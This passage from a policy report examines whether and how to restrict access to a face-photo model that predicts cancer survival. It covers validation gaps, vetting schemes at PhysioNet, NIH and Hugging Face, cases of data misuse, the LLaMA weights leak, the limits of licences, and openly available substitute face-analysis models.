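Here *p* is the share of patients in the group of interest, which in Boston was the 33% who looked at least five years older than they were. Their adjusted hazard ratio was 1.21. Detecting an equal effect in Black patients would take about 980 deaths among them. About 4.9% of the Boston test group was Black. If that share holds for all 38,211 patients, and if Black patients died at the overall rate of 36%, about 670 of them died. With that many deaths, the study would miss a real effect of this size about one time in three, and adjusting for other factors makes a miss more likely.

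So the data leave open whether the age measure works for Black patients. To find out, an outside group would need the weights and about 2,700 Black patients with a similar death rate, probably from several hospitals. It should also check whether the model estimates their ages less accurately. The correlation between estimated and actual age was 0.81 for Black patients and 0.86 for White patients, and a noisier estimate would weaken any link with survival.

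Both sides have some stake in this dispute. Mass General Brigham has filed for patents, and Bober is chief technology officer of Forecom.AI, which develops AI for clinical risk modelling. A third group with access to the weights would be more convincing than either side.

### Who has tested FaceAge

FaceAge's open weights allow independent tests but do not guarantee them. The group that built the model has published at least four clinical studies of it, but it is unclear whether any independent team has published one.

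After the original paper, Lee, Haugg and colleagues (2025) studied 24,556 radiotherapy patients aged 60 or over in *FaceAge as a biomarker for prognosis and treatment stratification*. Those who looked at least ten years older than they were had 1.26 times the adjusted hazard of death, and those who looked at least five years younger had 0.90 times. *Face age could predict cancer survival* reports the group's study of the speed of facial ageing in 2,276 patients.

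The fourth study partly answers the common criticism that nobody has compared the face with a doctor's impression of the patient. In *Multimodal Assessment of Biological Age Following Radiation Therapy*, Lee, Haugg and colleagues (2026) followed 670 people with early lung cancer and adjusted for performance status, a doctor's rating of how well a patient copes with daily life. Each extra decade of estimated age was still associated with 1.39 times the hazard. Poor performance status had a much stronger association, with 2.43 times the hazard. Only 21 of the patients were Black and four were Asian.

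These studies provide less independent evidence than one might expect from their number. The 24,556 patients had radiotherapy between 2008 and 2023, the same years as the Boston patients in the FAHR-Face study, and many are probably the same people. The Dutch patients in that study are different people, but several of the developers, including Hugo Aerts, list the Dutch clinic among their affiliations. If the group has overlooked a flaw in how it selects patients or crops photographs, it could repeat that flaw from one study to the next.

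### The argument over Google's breast-cancer model

Aerts, who directs the Boston programme and is one of the two senior researchers on FAHR-Face, took a public position on openness six years before FAHR-Face was published. In January 2020, a Google Health team led by Scott McKinney reported in *Nature* that an AI system had outperformed radiologists at breast-cancer screening. The study made headlines worldwide, according to *Scientists voice concerns call for transparency and reproducibility in AI research*, a press release from UHN, the Toronto hospital network where the lead critic worked.

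That October, Haibe-Kains, Adam and colleagues objected in *Transparency and reproducibility in artificial intelligence* (2020) that the missing details and code undermined the study's scientific value. Aerts is the last named author, a position that usually goes to a senior researcher. The first author, Benjamin Haibe-Kains, later co-authored the FaceAge paper.

Google's team had argued that its written methods were detailed enough to "support replication with non-proprietary libraries". The critics answered that a description in words can hide much complexity, and that small differences in code can greatly change the results, as *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022) recounts. Outside the journal, Haibe-Kains described Google's paper as an exciting study that "has nothing to do with science". The critics also wanted the trained model. They acknowledged that releasing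 it might reveal something about the patients whose data it was trained on, and suggested differential privacy as a remedy.

In the same issue, McKinney, Karthikesalingam and colleagues (2020) defended their caution about data in *Reply to: Transparency and reproducibility in artificial intelligence*. They argued that wide release changes the balance of risks and benefits for patients, and that hospitals rarely publish large collections of breast scans with known outcomes.

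Both sides had a point. Google's argument justifies keeping the scans private but not withholding the code, and it justifies withholding the weights only if they reveal something about patients.

Two differences from the Google case make it too simple to accuse Aerts of abandoning his principles over FAHR-Face. His group has published its training code, which Google had not. A breast-cancer model is also almost useless for spying on people, because nobody can take a mammogram without the person's cooperation, so the 2020 critics could ask for the weights without worrying much about misuse. The developers of a face model do have to worry about it. But the scientific half of the critics' argument applies unchanged to FAHR-FaceSurvival.

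### "Available on request"

Many developers do not publish their model weights but offer to share them with researchers who ask. *Transcriptome-informed multi-modal AI for predicting neoadjuvant therapy response from breast cancer biopsies* (2026) is typical. Academic researchers may receive the model for non-commercial work if their institution approves and signs an agreement. The developers decide case by case and take commercial considerations into account. This is a form of restricted release with no published criteria and no deadline for an answer.

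When developers offer to share a model's weights on request, outsiders can't tell how often the developers agree. Sending the file takes little effort, but developers have a reason to refuse because a finished model is valuable to competitors. They should therefore publish how many people asked for the file and how many received it.

Other developers release enough for readers to check the statistics but not the model. *Beyond Size and Growth* (2025), a study of lung-cancer screening, comes with the model's predictions and the code that evaluates them, but the model is private because of patents and internal software. A reader can confirm that the reported accuracy follows from the predictions, but cannot run the model on a new scan. The paper cites Haibe-Kains and colleagues in support of transparency, yet it offers a written description "to facilitate replication with non-proprietary libraries",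 almost the same wording as the assurance Haibe-Kains and colleagues had rejected.

### What journals and conferences require

To publish in the Nature journals, authors must give readers access to data, code and materials without undue restrictions. They must disclose any restrictions when they submit the paper, and editors and reviewers can ask to see custom code that is central to its claims. The Lancet journals, which published both FaceAge and FAHR-Face, require only that each research paper state what data the authors will share, with whom and when, and the answer can be that they will share none. Both sets of rules developed around data and code and leave authors considerable freedom over trained weights.

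NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, asks authors in its 2025 checklist whether they have described safeguards for releasing any model or data set with a high risk of misuse. Its guidance gives usage rules, access limits and safety filters as examples. The organisers acknowledge that effective safeguards are difficult to provide and ask authors to make a good-faith effort.

Under the same checklist, authors may limit a model to registered users, but other researchers should have some way to reproduce or verify the results. If the FAHR-Face group had submitted its work there, giving the survival model's weights to vetted laboratories would have met the requests about both misuse and reproducibility. Publishing the training code alone would have met only the request about misuse.

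## How does vetting work, and whom does it admit?

Vetting can show fairly reliably who an applicant is and where they work, but it reveals little about what they will do with the weights. It is unclear whether AIM-Harvard has set up an application procedure for FAHR-Face, so the best evidence comes from organisations that already screen people who ask for medical data, photographs of faces or trained models. Their checks are good at screening out careless or unqualified applicants but bad at catching a qualified applicant who lies.

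### An application, step by step

Suppose the Lyon laboratory applies for the weights of FAHR-FaceSurvival. The developer must first check that the applicant is a real researcher. PhysioNet, the medical data repository of a laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), recommends a university email address or a linked profile on ORCID, a register of researchers (*What is credentialing?*). Anyone can open an ORCID profile and enter a false career, so PhysioNet's staff also look at who added each entry. An entry that came directly from a university or publisher inspires more confidence than one from the researcher (ORCID, 2022). But at most about one applicant in eight had linked a profile at the time, since PhysioNet gained about 190 linked profiles a month while its staff reviewed about 350 applications a week.

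PhysioNet also contacts a referee, who for students and postdoctoral researchers is their supervisor, according to Georgia Tech's *April 16, 2026 BME-Sponsored Biomedical STAR-AI Hackathon* (2026). These checks catch invented applicants, but they do not show who will use the account. UK Biobank, which holds health data on about 500,000 British volunteers, found some of its data for sale on a Chinese website in April 2026. In two cases, hospitals told UK Biobank that someone outside the approved project had used a registered colleague's login, but UK Biobank could not verify this independently (UK Biobank, 2026).

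The developer then checks the applicant's institution. A work email address shows that a university has given someone an account, but not that it supports the project. By contrast, a request for genetic data from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) goes to an official at the applicant's institution and then to an NIH data access committee, according to NIH's *Starting Point to Applying for dbGaP Data*. People can still fake affiliations. McIntire (2026) reports in *Genetic Data From Over 20,000 U.S. Children Misused for ‘Race Science’* that a researcher in China obtained American children's data in 2024 by faking a link to a US university.

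If the Lyon group plans to photograph patients, the developer can also ask for its ethics approval. An approval letter shows that people outside the laboratory have read the plan, but it doesn't cover uses that the plan leaves out. Many schemes also require a course on research ethics, which helps careless users avoid mistakes but which dishonest users can also pass.

Reviewers next assess the statement of intended use. They can spot a proposal that makes no scientific sense, does not need the weights or openly describes a forbidden use, but they cannot tell from the statement whether a sensible proposal describes what the applicant really intends to do.

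If the reviewer approves, the applicant signs a data use agreement. Under PhysioNet's agreement for credentialed data, users promise to use the data only for lawful scientific research and to publish their code if they publish results. Its agreement for restricted data forbids users from identifying anyone in the data or sharing their access. Users who break a signed agreement can't claim they didn't know the rules, and the owner has grounds to act against them, but the signature doesn't help the owner detect violations.

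These agreements would need an extra clause for a face model. They protect the people whose records are in the data, but someone who has FAHR-FaceSurvival can also harm people who were never patients at the Boston hospitals. The agreement should therefore allow recipients to run the model only on people who have consented and are covered by an approved study.

After delivering the file, the developer depends largely on what the recipient chooses to report. NIH requires users to reapply every year and to report any violation within 24 hours of finding it. The developer can withdraw access, which stops further downloads but does not remove copies the recipient already has.

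### Why the purpose is hardest to check

A university can confirm that an applicant works there, and a court can hold the university to a signed contract, but nobody except the applicant can confirm what they intend to do next year.

McIntire describes a case in which the checks on the person and the institution worked but the check on the purpose failed. In April 2018 Bryan Pesta, a professor of management at Cleveland State University, asked NIH for data on about 9,500 children in Philadelphia, saying he wanted to compare brain size and cognitive abilities in men and women. A month earlier a collaborator, the graduate student John Fuerst, had told him by email that a focus on gender would be "a sneaky way" to get data for work on race and intelligence. Another member of the group advised masking such studies "with usual medical terms".

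NIH approved the request, and in August 2019 Pesta, Fuerst and two others published a paper that claimed European ancestry was linked to intelligence, probably for genetic reasons. NIH ordered Pesta to stop work and opened an investigation. About a year later, while the investigation was still open, it approved his request for data from a second study, the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) Study of more than 11,000 children. In 2021 NIH suspended his access for three years, its most severe penalty up to then, and in 2022 his university fired him. Pesta denies misleading NIH.

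Pesta's misuse was discovered because his paper differed so plainly from his proposal, but misuse of a face model could be harder to recognise. A laboratory might propose to test whether FAHR-FaceSurvival predicts how long healthy people live. The test would be worthwhile, since the developers trained the model only on radiotherapy patients, but a life insurer would want the same study before using the model on applicants. A reviewer who approved an honest proposal could therefore still help the insurer.

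Vetting applicants by their stated purpose can also turn away candid ones. A researcher who wanted to warn the public that the FAHR-Face backbone could reveal sexual orientation would have to describe the misuse that reviewers are looking for. NIH discourages research that could stigmatise groups, and Adam Candeub, the top lawyer at the US Federal Communications Commission, has compared this policy to the persecution of Galileo. A committee that judges purposes does have some power over which questions scientists may ask, though the comparison to Galileo is overblown.

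A developer can make the check more useful by approving narrow plans. The FACES database, a collection of photographs of facial expressions, requires a separate signed form for each study and from each researcher. Users must also send back copies of their published papers, which the database's managers can compare with the forms. This comparison can catch only misuse that ends in a publication. One of Pesta's collaborators wrote in an email that unpublished analyses were still useful because they "allow us to validate our beliefs privately". An insurer or employer misusing a model would also have no reason to publish.

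### How existing schemes differ

PhysioNet already applies its checks to trained models as well as data. Azizi, Freyberg and colleagues used it to share Google networks pre-trained on chest X-rays and tissue slides (*Medical AI Research Foundations*, 2023). Users must pass PhysioNet's checks, complete a course and sign terms written for these models. The networks produce embeddings, not diagnoses, so their closest counterpart in the Boston group's work is the FAHR-Face backbone, which the group promised in 2025 to make public. Google may have had a legal reason for its greater caution, since some of the X-rays came from a restricted-access collection.

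The GestaltMatcher Database (GMDB) holds photographs and clinical records of people with rare genetic conditions, many of which affect the shape of the face. To open an account, an applicant must prove a medical or research background or be invited by a colleague who has an account, according to the database's *How do I sign up for GMDB?*. Using the data for research then requires approval from the Scientific Advisory Board. Only independent researchers with a permanent post equivalent to a full professorship can submit proposals, according to *How can I request the data included in GMDB?*. The board also decides whether the project falls within the database's existing ethics approval. The database lists approved projects publicly, so outsiders can notice a study that does not match an approved project.

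A model trained on these photographs is much easier to request. A doctoral student needs a professor to request the photographs, but can request the model's weights without one. The weights are on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, under the title *GestaltMatcher-Arc (GMDB)*. Users have to share their contact details and accept conditions, and the page mentions no review. The model ranked the correct syndrome first in 52.5% of 476 test cases. Its uploader warns users not to redistribute it publicly without checking the database's agreement.

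Owners of gated models on Hugging Face choose between automatic and manual approval. Automatic approval, the default, gives the file to anyone who shares their personal information, according to Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*. Under manual approval, the owner decides each request. In both cases access goes to individuals rather than organisations, and the owner can revoke it at any time. Users cannot apply again after a rejection. One rejected applicant, hallowheart, appealed on the model's public discussion page. The post, *Request for reconsideration of gated model access*, gives an affiliation with the Harbin Institute of Technology in China but no reason for the refusal.

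Microsoft restricts a face service that it runs on its own computers, so customers never receive the weights. It announced the policy in June 2022 and gave existing customers a year to get their uses approved, according to Microsoft's *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition*. Customers who want to identify or verify faces must now pick a permitted use case on a registration form, and Microsoft may later ask them to reconfirm their details. Anyone can use the part of the service that only finds faces in a picture, but only customers who work directly with a Microsoft account team are eligible for the rest. A small university laboratory would therefore probably not qualify, although it would probably be admitted by PhysioNet.

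| Scheme | What it controls | Who can apply | Check on purpose | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhysioNet, credentialed access | Medical data and some model weights | People with a legitimate research interest, including students | General purpose stated in the application | Repository staff |
| GestaltMatcher Database | Patients' photographs and records | Permanent professors or equivalent | Research proposal | Scientific Advisory Board |
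| FACES database | Photographs of facial expressions | Individual researchers | Separate form for each study | The database's technical agent |
| Hugging Face, automatic | Weights or data | Anyone who shares contact details | None beyond accepting any conditions | Nobody |
| Hugging Face, manual | Weights or data | Anyone | Whatever the owner asks for | The owner |
| Microsoft, face service | Use of an online service | Customers with a Microsoft account team | Choice of a permitted use case | Microsoft |

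### Applications, refusals and known breaches

Reviewing applications properly takes a lot of work. If PhysioNet's staff spent only ten minutes on each of the 350 applications they received weekly in 2022, the reviews took 58 hours a week. That April, PhysioNet (2022) warned applicants of delays of up to 45 days. It now says the wait is typically one to two weeks. Microsoft normally replies within 5 to 10 business days.

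Figures on refusals are scarcer. GAO, the US government's audit office, reported in 2025 that NIH received about 47,200 requests for restricted genetic data in the 2023 fiscal year and approved around 78%, leaving roughly 10,400 unapproved. The committees mainly check whether the proposed research fits what participants consented to, so this figure does not measure how many applicants had bad aims.

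Known breaches are rare. By July 2018 NIH had approved 42,292 requests and found 38 violations, or about 0.1%, according to NIH's *Categories, Statistics, and Summary Information on Policy Violations*. McIntire counts at least 63 incidents from 2007 to early 2026, against more than 92,000 approvals, or about 0.07%.

Several of the early violations were vetting failures. NIH's *Summary of Database of Genotype and Phenotype (dbGaP) Policy Compliance Violations* (2018) lists two requests that committees approved by mistake and one refusal that a software bug recorded as an approval. In at least seven other cases, approved users did research that they had not described in their requests or that went beyond the approved scope. NIH usually suspended these users for three or six months.

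The true rate of violations could be much higher, because NIH depends on annual reviews, confessions and whistleblowers to find them. GAO found that NIH did not proactively check whether users followed its security rules. UK Biobank already ran automated searches for its data on websites where researchers share code, but it learned of the Chinese sales listings from an anonymous tip. A developer with a much smaller staff would probably miss more violations.

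The NIH figures are also hard to reconcile. An approval rate of 78% in 2023 would mean about 36,800 approvals that year, or 40% of the total that NIH reports for nearly two decades. The two counts probably use different definitions, and GAO's may include annual renewals, so combining them would not give a reliable estimate of how well the screening works.

### What screening can achieve

In an invented example, 200 people apply for the FAHR-FaceSurvival weights, and four of them mean to misuse the model. Review stops three of those four but also wrongly refuses a tenth of the other 196, or about 20 people. The weights go to about 176 honest applicants and one who means to misuse the model. Only three of the 23 or so people refused (13%) meant to misuse it, so a developer should let refused applicants appeal.

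Whether this is a good bargain depends on the kind of harm. If one bad applicant wanted to screen job candidates and another to score neighbours' photographs, each would do separate damage, and review would prevent about three quarters of it. But a single bad recipient who posted the file online could undo the whole restriction. The important number is then the chance that at least one gets through. If review stops each of the four independently with a probability of 0.75, that chance is

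1 − 0.75⁴ ≈ 0.68

To bring it down to 10%, reviewers would have to reject more than 97% of bad applicants. No scheme described here has been shown to do that, and stricter reviewers would almost certainly also reject more of the honest applicants.

A defender of vetting could answer that the example leaves out everyone who never applies. If ten more people with bad aims would have downloaded the weights from an open page but will not give their names to a reviewer, the restriction keeps out 13 of 14. This deterrent effect may be the main benefit of vetting, though it is very hard to measure. Forms and delays also deter an uncounted number of honest researchers.

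### Whom the word "academic" leaves out and lets in

An academic-only rule uses the applicant's employer as a proxy for their purpose. It is easy to apply, but it excludes some of the people best placed to find faults in a face model, such as journalists. McIntire, a newspaper reporter, revealed that ABCD data had been misused, which NIH had not publicly reported. A reporter who wanted to test whether FAHR-FaceSurvival overestimates women's risk would not qualify for the weights. Nor would a cancer patients' association, although the model was trained on photographs of cancer patients. The rule would also exclude small firms, though some might want the weights for the uses the developer fears.

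Researchers in poor countries can fail such a rule even when they are academics. A hospital doctor in Kampala may have no university post, and her country may have few permanent professors who could apply for her. Small fees are also harder to afford there. In the forum post *Need Access to RadGraph2 Dataset from PhysioNet*, an independent learner who had passed PhysioNet's identity check could not afford the required course. PhysioNet offers a free route, but applicants can easily miss that they have to select MIT as their affiliation even if they work elsewhere. Excluding such people would be a particular scientific loss for FAHR-FaceSurvival, because few of its Boston test patients were not White.

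Some rules exclude whole countries. In April 2024 NIH told its committees to reject all new requests from "countries of concern", a US category that includes China. Applicants from these countries made about 7% of requests in the 2023 fiscal year, or roughly 3,300, and the committees approved them at the same rate as others. NIH officials told GAO that none of the 40 violations confirmed between July 2018 and May 2024 involved these countries. They defended the ban by citing doubts about some applicants' identities and the work of reviewing so many requests. The later attempts to sell UK Biobank data, which came from approved projects at Chinese hospitals, make the ban look more reasonable. But it still excludes many honest researchers and gives dishonest ones a reason to fake an affiliation.

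The same academic-only rule would admit a university laboratory that works for an insurer, a police force or an army, because checking the applicant's employer would reveal no problem. Pesta and Fuerst, for example, financed their research through their own foundation. According to McIntire, the foundation received tens of thousands of dollars from the Pioneer Fund, which has long backed work linked to eugenics. Many academics also have a second job, as Miroslaw Bober does at a clinical AI company. He would be a useful tester of the model, but his company might be a competitor.

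People care who uses their data. Thirty-one participants withdrew from UK Biobank after press reports about insurers' use of it, and another 166 withdrew after reports about researchers in China.

It would be better to ask about partners directly. Microsoft forbids use of its face recognition "by or for" a police department in the United States, which would also cover a university doing police work. A developer could similarly forbid any use on behalf of insurers or employers, and require applicants to name their funders and everyone who will see individual scores. Applicants could lie about this too, but it is easier to prove that someone hid a contract than that they hid an intention. The University of New South Wales is more open with a face-matching test that police also use. According to its *GFMT2 Database Access*, the university reviews requests from both researchers and professional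 users, so practitioners don't need an academic to apply for them.

Defenders of academic access reply that universities give their staff strong reasons to follow the rules. Pesta lost his job, and UK Biobank banned whole hospitals, which gives colleagues a reason to watch one another. After the UK Biobank data appeared for sale, the Health Research Authority, which regulates British health research, argued in *Our response to concerns over UK Biobank data* that the rule-breakers did not represent the "overwhelming majority" of UK researchers. That is very likely true, but it offers limited reassurance if one leaked file is enough to allow misuse.

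The ABCD Study's *Good open science improves the lives of America's youth* makes a stronger case, crediting the study's open model with more than 1,800 peer-reviewed articles. It also disputes that Pesta published 16 articles with the study's data, and blames the later material on someone he shared the data with. McIntire attributes the 16 papers to the whole group, so the two accounts differ less than they seem to. The ABCD scientists acknowledge that access controls "cannot protect against analytic and interpretive misuse" and want journals and other researchers to challenge bad work. Such public criticism can discredit a racist paper but cannot help a job applicant whom an employer has secretly scored.

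### Who should decide

Developers who review applications themselves understand the model and can answer quickly. They also have a conflict of interest, because the applicants most likely to find a serious error are critics and competitors. Mass General Brigham has filed for patents, so if its own researchers rejected an applicant, the decision would look suspicious even if they had good grounds.

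An independent committee removes most of that conflict, but it can still make poor decisions. NIH's committees were independent of the scientists who had collected the children's data, yet NIH approved Pesta's second request while it was investigating him over the first. A committee therefore needs to know about earlier complaints against an applicant, preferably including those made to other institutions. A committee may also cost more than a single developer with a few hundred applicants can afford.

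Google's arrangement with PhysioNet is a workable compromise. Google's researchers supplied the weights and the terms, and PhysioNet's staff decide which applicants to approve, using a process that already serves thousands of them. For FAHR-FaceSurvival, the outside reviewers would also need a detailed study plan, since PhysioNet's usual statement of general purpose is too vague for a model that predicts death. The Boston group could advise them on whether a plan makes technical sense but could not reject it. The software behind PhysioNet is open source, and the University of Toronto has begun using it for a medical AI project. A hospital could therefore run the same process itself, but its own staff would then again decide whether its critics get access.

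## Does a restriction keep the capability from misusers?

Vetting controls only who gets the weights from the developer. A recipient can pass the file on, and someone the developer refuses can look for a similar model elsewhere. Restricting an age estimator would achieve little today, because anyone can download a good one. Outsiders don't have the photographs needed to build a close substitute for a model like FAHR-FaceSurvival, so restricting it would achieve more.

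### The LLaMA leak

In February 2023 Meta released LLaMA, a family of language models, to researchers it approved case by case. CyberScoop reported that somebody posted a download link on the message board 4chan in early March, and copies soon spread by torrent. Torrent users send pieces of a file directly to one another, so there is no central copy to delete.

In June 2023, two US senators wrote to Meta, calling the protections "seemingly minimal" and asking how many researchers it had approved and by what criteria (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, 2023). Without those answers, it is hard to say whether stricter vetting would have helped, especially since the person who leaked the file may have had excellent credentials.

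LLaMA is an imperfect comparison because far more people want a language model than a face model. But a single recipient can leak the file, even by accident, for example by uploading a project folder that still contains the weights. If, for illustration, each laboratory independently had a 1% chance of leaking the file, the chance of at least one leak would be about 11% for 12 laboratories and 39% for 50. Admitting more researchers for good scientific reasons therefore also makes a leak more likely.

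### Face datasets that outlived their withdrawal

Developers who try to recall something they have already shared usually find that other versions are still circulating. *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021) traced what happened to two image datasets after their creators withdrew them in April 2019. MS-Celeb-1M held about 10 million images that Microsoft researchers had gathered without the subjects' consent. DukeMTMC came from video of people walking around Duke University's campus.

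The researchers examined about a fifth of the papers that cited each collection or its derivatives. In those published in 2020, they found 54 uses of MS-Celeb-1M and 73 of DukeMTMC, counting derivatives, which implies several hundred uses in all. Some of these projects had probably begun before the withdrawal, but their authors still published afterwards.

The original MS-Celeb-1M was still available from a torrent site and the Internet Archive, and 20 code repositories still offered models trained on it. Peng and colleagues could not find the original DukeMTMC anywhere, but this made little difference because 72 of its 73 uses relied on derived datasets. Of those 72, 63 relied on the same dataset, a set of cropped images of people used for recognising the same person across different cameras.

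Both collections had been widely available before 2019, so they show how hard it is to recall something already released rather than how often vetted recipients leak. Their creators also handled the withdrawal poorly. Microsoft said only that "the research challenge is over", and neither team clearly told researchers to stop using the pictures. A developer with a list of recipients could at least write to each of them. The DukeMTMC case suggests that the developer's data use agreement should also cover fine-tuned versions of the model, since a recipient's version may become more widely used than the original.

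### A model made from restricted photographs

The GestaltMatcher Database controls access to its patients' photographs, but by July 2026 a third party had trained its own version of the GestaltMatcher network on them and posted the weights on a public website as *GestaltMatcher-Arc (GMDB)*. The uploader started with a recognition network trained on about 17 million faces of 360,000 people, then fine-tuned it on the patients' photographs for 50 rounds. The model turns a face into 512 numbers and compares them with typical values for each genetic syndrome. In the database's standard test, its first ten suggestions included the correct syndrome for 74.2% of patients.

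Researchers need a scientific board's approval to use the photographs, but anyone who accepts the download page's conditions can get the model weights, even though the uploader warns against redistributing them. It is unclear whether the uploader had the board's permission, so the upload may not be a breach.

Even when a model is released with permission, someone who could never have obtained the photographs it was trained on can get much of their value, including the ability to guess at a genetic disorder from a stranger's picture. The patients are also at risk, because membership inference could show that a child's photograph was in the training data, and therefore that the child probably has a rare genetic condition.

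### What a licence can enforce

Some developers rely on licences to control how their models are used after download. Non-commercial licences, like the one on the FAHR-Face weights in May 2026, forbid business use, while responsible-use licences forbid particular behaviour, such as surveillance. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (Contractor, McDuff and colleagues, 2020) proposed responsible-use licences as a way to make ethical conditions on software legally enforceable.

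In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, Henderson and Lemley (2024) conclude that many terms-of-use restrictions on open weights are probably unenforceable in the United States. A licence usually permits something that copyright would otherwise forbid. But copyright requires a human author, and a training program sets the weights, so they may not be protected by copyright at all.

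The developer could instead sue for breach of contract, but a person who got the file from a torrent never agreed to a contract. If the person did agree to one, federal copyright law may still override terms that mainly restrict copying. Henderson and Lemley therefore want legislators to ban misuse directly and developers to put more effort into technical protections.

Their argument is still untested. They wrote that the law would stay unsettled until someone brought a test case, and *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) still found no settled precedent on copyright in weights. A signed data use agreement has a stronger legal basis than a licence on a web page because the developer knows who accepted it, but the agreement does not bind anyone else who obtains a copy of the model.

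Developers have enforced their terms by sending legal notices. In March 2023 Meta sent GitHub a copyright complaint about a repository that helped people download LLaMA. GitHub applied it to the repository and its copies, 403 in all, according to a note on Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023). In 2026 a free-software project called Heretic removed its modified versions of Meta's later Llama models after a legal notice, according to AI-Radar's *Meta's Legal Notice and Heretic's Response*. Neither case required a court to rule on Meta's claims. Such notices work on people who publish under a known name or on a site that acts on complaints, but an insurer that quietly ran a face model on its own computers would not receive one.

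Many people ignore licences or lose track of them. The MS-Celeb-1M dataset was for non-commercial research only, but Peng and colleagues found the same limit in just three of the 21 repositories that had released models trained on it. They also found 14 online discussions about whether companies may use models trained on non-commercial data. One participant wrote that "more or less everyone" assumes they may, because it would be extremely inconvenient if they could not. The researchers acknowledge that this evidence is anecdotal.

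Licence breaches are also hard to detect. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (2025) argues that developers lack good ways to track what users do with a model once they have it. The problem is especially bad for a face model, since its only output may be a number that the user never shows to anyone.

### What anyone can already download

A person who is refused access to a restricted model may not need a leaked copy, because other face-analysis models are public. TimmaJ's *Age, Gender and Race Prediction from Faces* offers three models on Hugging Face that anyone can run with a few lines of code. TimmaJ trained them on 116,504 public photographs and tested them on 2,000 advertising pictures, half of them AI-generated. The age estimates differed from human annotators' judgements by 4.98 years on average, and the race labels matched the annotators' labels 81% of the time.

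FAHR-FaceAge's average error of 5.1 years comes from a different test, so the numbers are not strictly comparable, but withholding that model would clearly not stop anyone from estimating ages. The open race model seriously undercounts Hispanic people. It classed 0.65% of the people in the advertisements as Hispanic, while the annotators classed 10.6% as Hispanic. The licence allows only non-commercial research because TimmaJ carried over that condition from one of the training sets.

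Open models for more intimate traits also exist. Wu, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAHBU*, published weights and training code for 11 kinds of face analysis, including pain, severity of depression and personality. The depression and personality models need video rather than a single photograph. The toolkit has a graphical interface for people who can't program. An employer who wanted to screen interview videos for signs of depression could therefore start without help from a hospital, though the results might be poor. Wu and colleagues also describe older free packages, such as InsightFace, which recognises faces and estimates age and gender.

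People who want to train their own model can find public photographs as well. For *Improving Face Age Prediction by Using Multiple-Angle Photos*, a group in Budapest used mugshots of about 51,000 people in Illinois prisons, mostly from a collection in the public domain. The model's average error was 3.1 years on mugshots of other prisoners and 9.23 years on everyday pictures of famous people. It would therefore suit someone with passport-style photographs much better than someone copying pictures from social media.

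An open age estimator can also give some indication of a person's risk of death. In *Face photo-based age acceleration predicts all-cause mortality and differs among occupations*, Király, Fejes and Kerepesi (2025) trained models on 442,110 photographs of famous people. Middle-aged and older people who looked old for their age tended to die sooner, as in the FaceAge studies. The group offers the model on a website for demonstrations and academic research.

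### Predicting lifespan from Wikipedia portraits

Some researchers have predicted the remaining years of life directly, without patient data. Fekrazad (2023) trained a model on portraits from Wikipedia and Wikidata, and published the portraits with the number of years each person had left to live. In *Uncertainty-Aware Remaining Lifespan Prediction from Images*, Kenneweg, Kenneweg and Hammer (2025) used this data to build a better model and compared it with a prediction from age alone, which the earlier study had not done.

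| Photographs | Age alone, average error | Fekrazad | Kenneweg and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 24,167 portraits | 8.62 years | 8.3 years | 7.48 years |
| Newer set of 5,672 portraits | 7.80 years | not tested | 4.79 years |

The first model was only about four months better than an estimate from the person's age and a table of American death rates, while the second was more than a year better on the same pictures.

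Kenneweg and colleagues did not have to train a large network. They took DINOv2, an open backbone with over a billion weights that was not built for faces, left it unchanged, and trained a small network on its output. For each face, the small network gives an estimate *μ* of the years left and a spread *σ* that expresses how uncertain the estimate is. If *y* is the true number of years, training minimises the average of

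½ [log *σ*² + (*y* − *μ*)² / *σ*²]

A large error adds less to the loss when the network has predicted a large *σ*, but the first term penalises a large *σ*, so the network minimises the loss by predicting a *σ* that matches the likely size of its error. On the newer portraits, its predicted errors were within 0.62 years of the real ones on average. The researchers published all their code and data.

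The error of 4.79 years is less impressive than it looks because people in the newer set had an average of 11.6 years left, compared with 30 in the original, which Kenneweg and colleagues acknowledge makes the task easier. The date of a photo probably also gives away part of the answer. Everyone in both sets died between 1990 and 2022, so a person photographed in 2015 had at most about seven years left, while a person photographed in 1945 had at least 45. A network that can tell a recent digital picture from an old print could exploit this without learning anything about health. Forecasts from the death-rate table don't have this advantage. The network might therefore predict a much earlier death for a living insurance applicant with a new selfie than their health warranted.

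In *FaceTTD*, Al Dajani, Glubokov and colleagues trained another lifespan model on portraits from Wikipedia and the film database IMDb. It also did much worse outside its own data, explaining only 12% to 25% of the variation in time to death, compared with 67% on data like its training set.

### What is still scarce

These public models are not close substitutes for FAHR-FaceSurvival, which can pick out cancer patients who are likely to die within months. Kenneweg and colleagues' network worked best for people with six to twelve years left to live and did worse for those who died within six years of the photograph.

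Photographs of patients with known dates of death are hard to get, and AIM-Harvard cannot share its own. Feng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Data Alone is Enough?*, describe the same shortage for children with rare genetic diseases, where patients are few and hospitals share little. They study whether artificial faces could make up for the shortage. If artificial faces could also do so for survival data, restricting the real model would protect less.

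Other hospitals can make their own collections, as the Copenhagen emergency researchers did. A life insurer that kept applicants' selfies could too, because it eventually learns when its customers die. The insurer would have to wait years for enough deaths, so withholding a hospital's model would delay it rather than stop it.

### How much harm a restriction prevents

The usual way to combine all this is marginal risk, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as the risk that a release adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. A simple version for restricted release needs five quantities:

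- *N* is the number of people who would misuse the model if they had it.
- *p*_open is the chance that each of them gets the weights under open release.
- *p*_restricted is the same chance under restricted release, including through leaks.
- *h* is the harm that each does with the model.
- *h*_substitute is the harm that each does with the best alternative if they don't get it.

Under open release, the expected harm is *N*[*p*_open × *h* + (1 − *p*_open) × *h*_substitute]. The expression for restricted release is the same with *p*_restricted in place of *p*_open. Subtracting one from the other gives

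harm prevented = *N*(*p*_open − *p*_restricted)(*h* − *h*_substitute)

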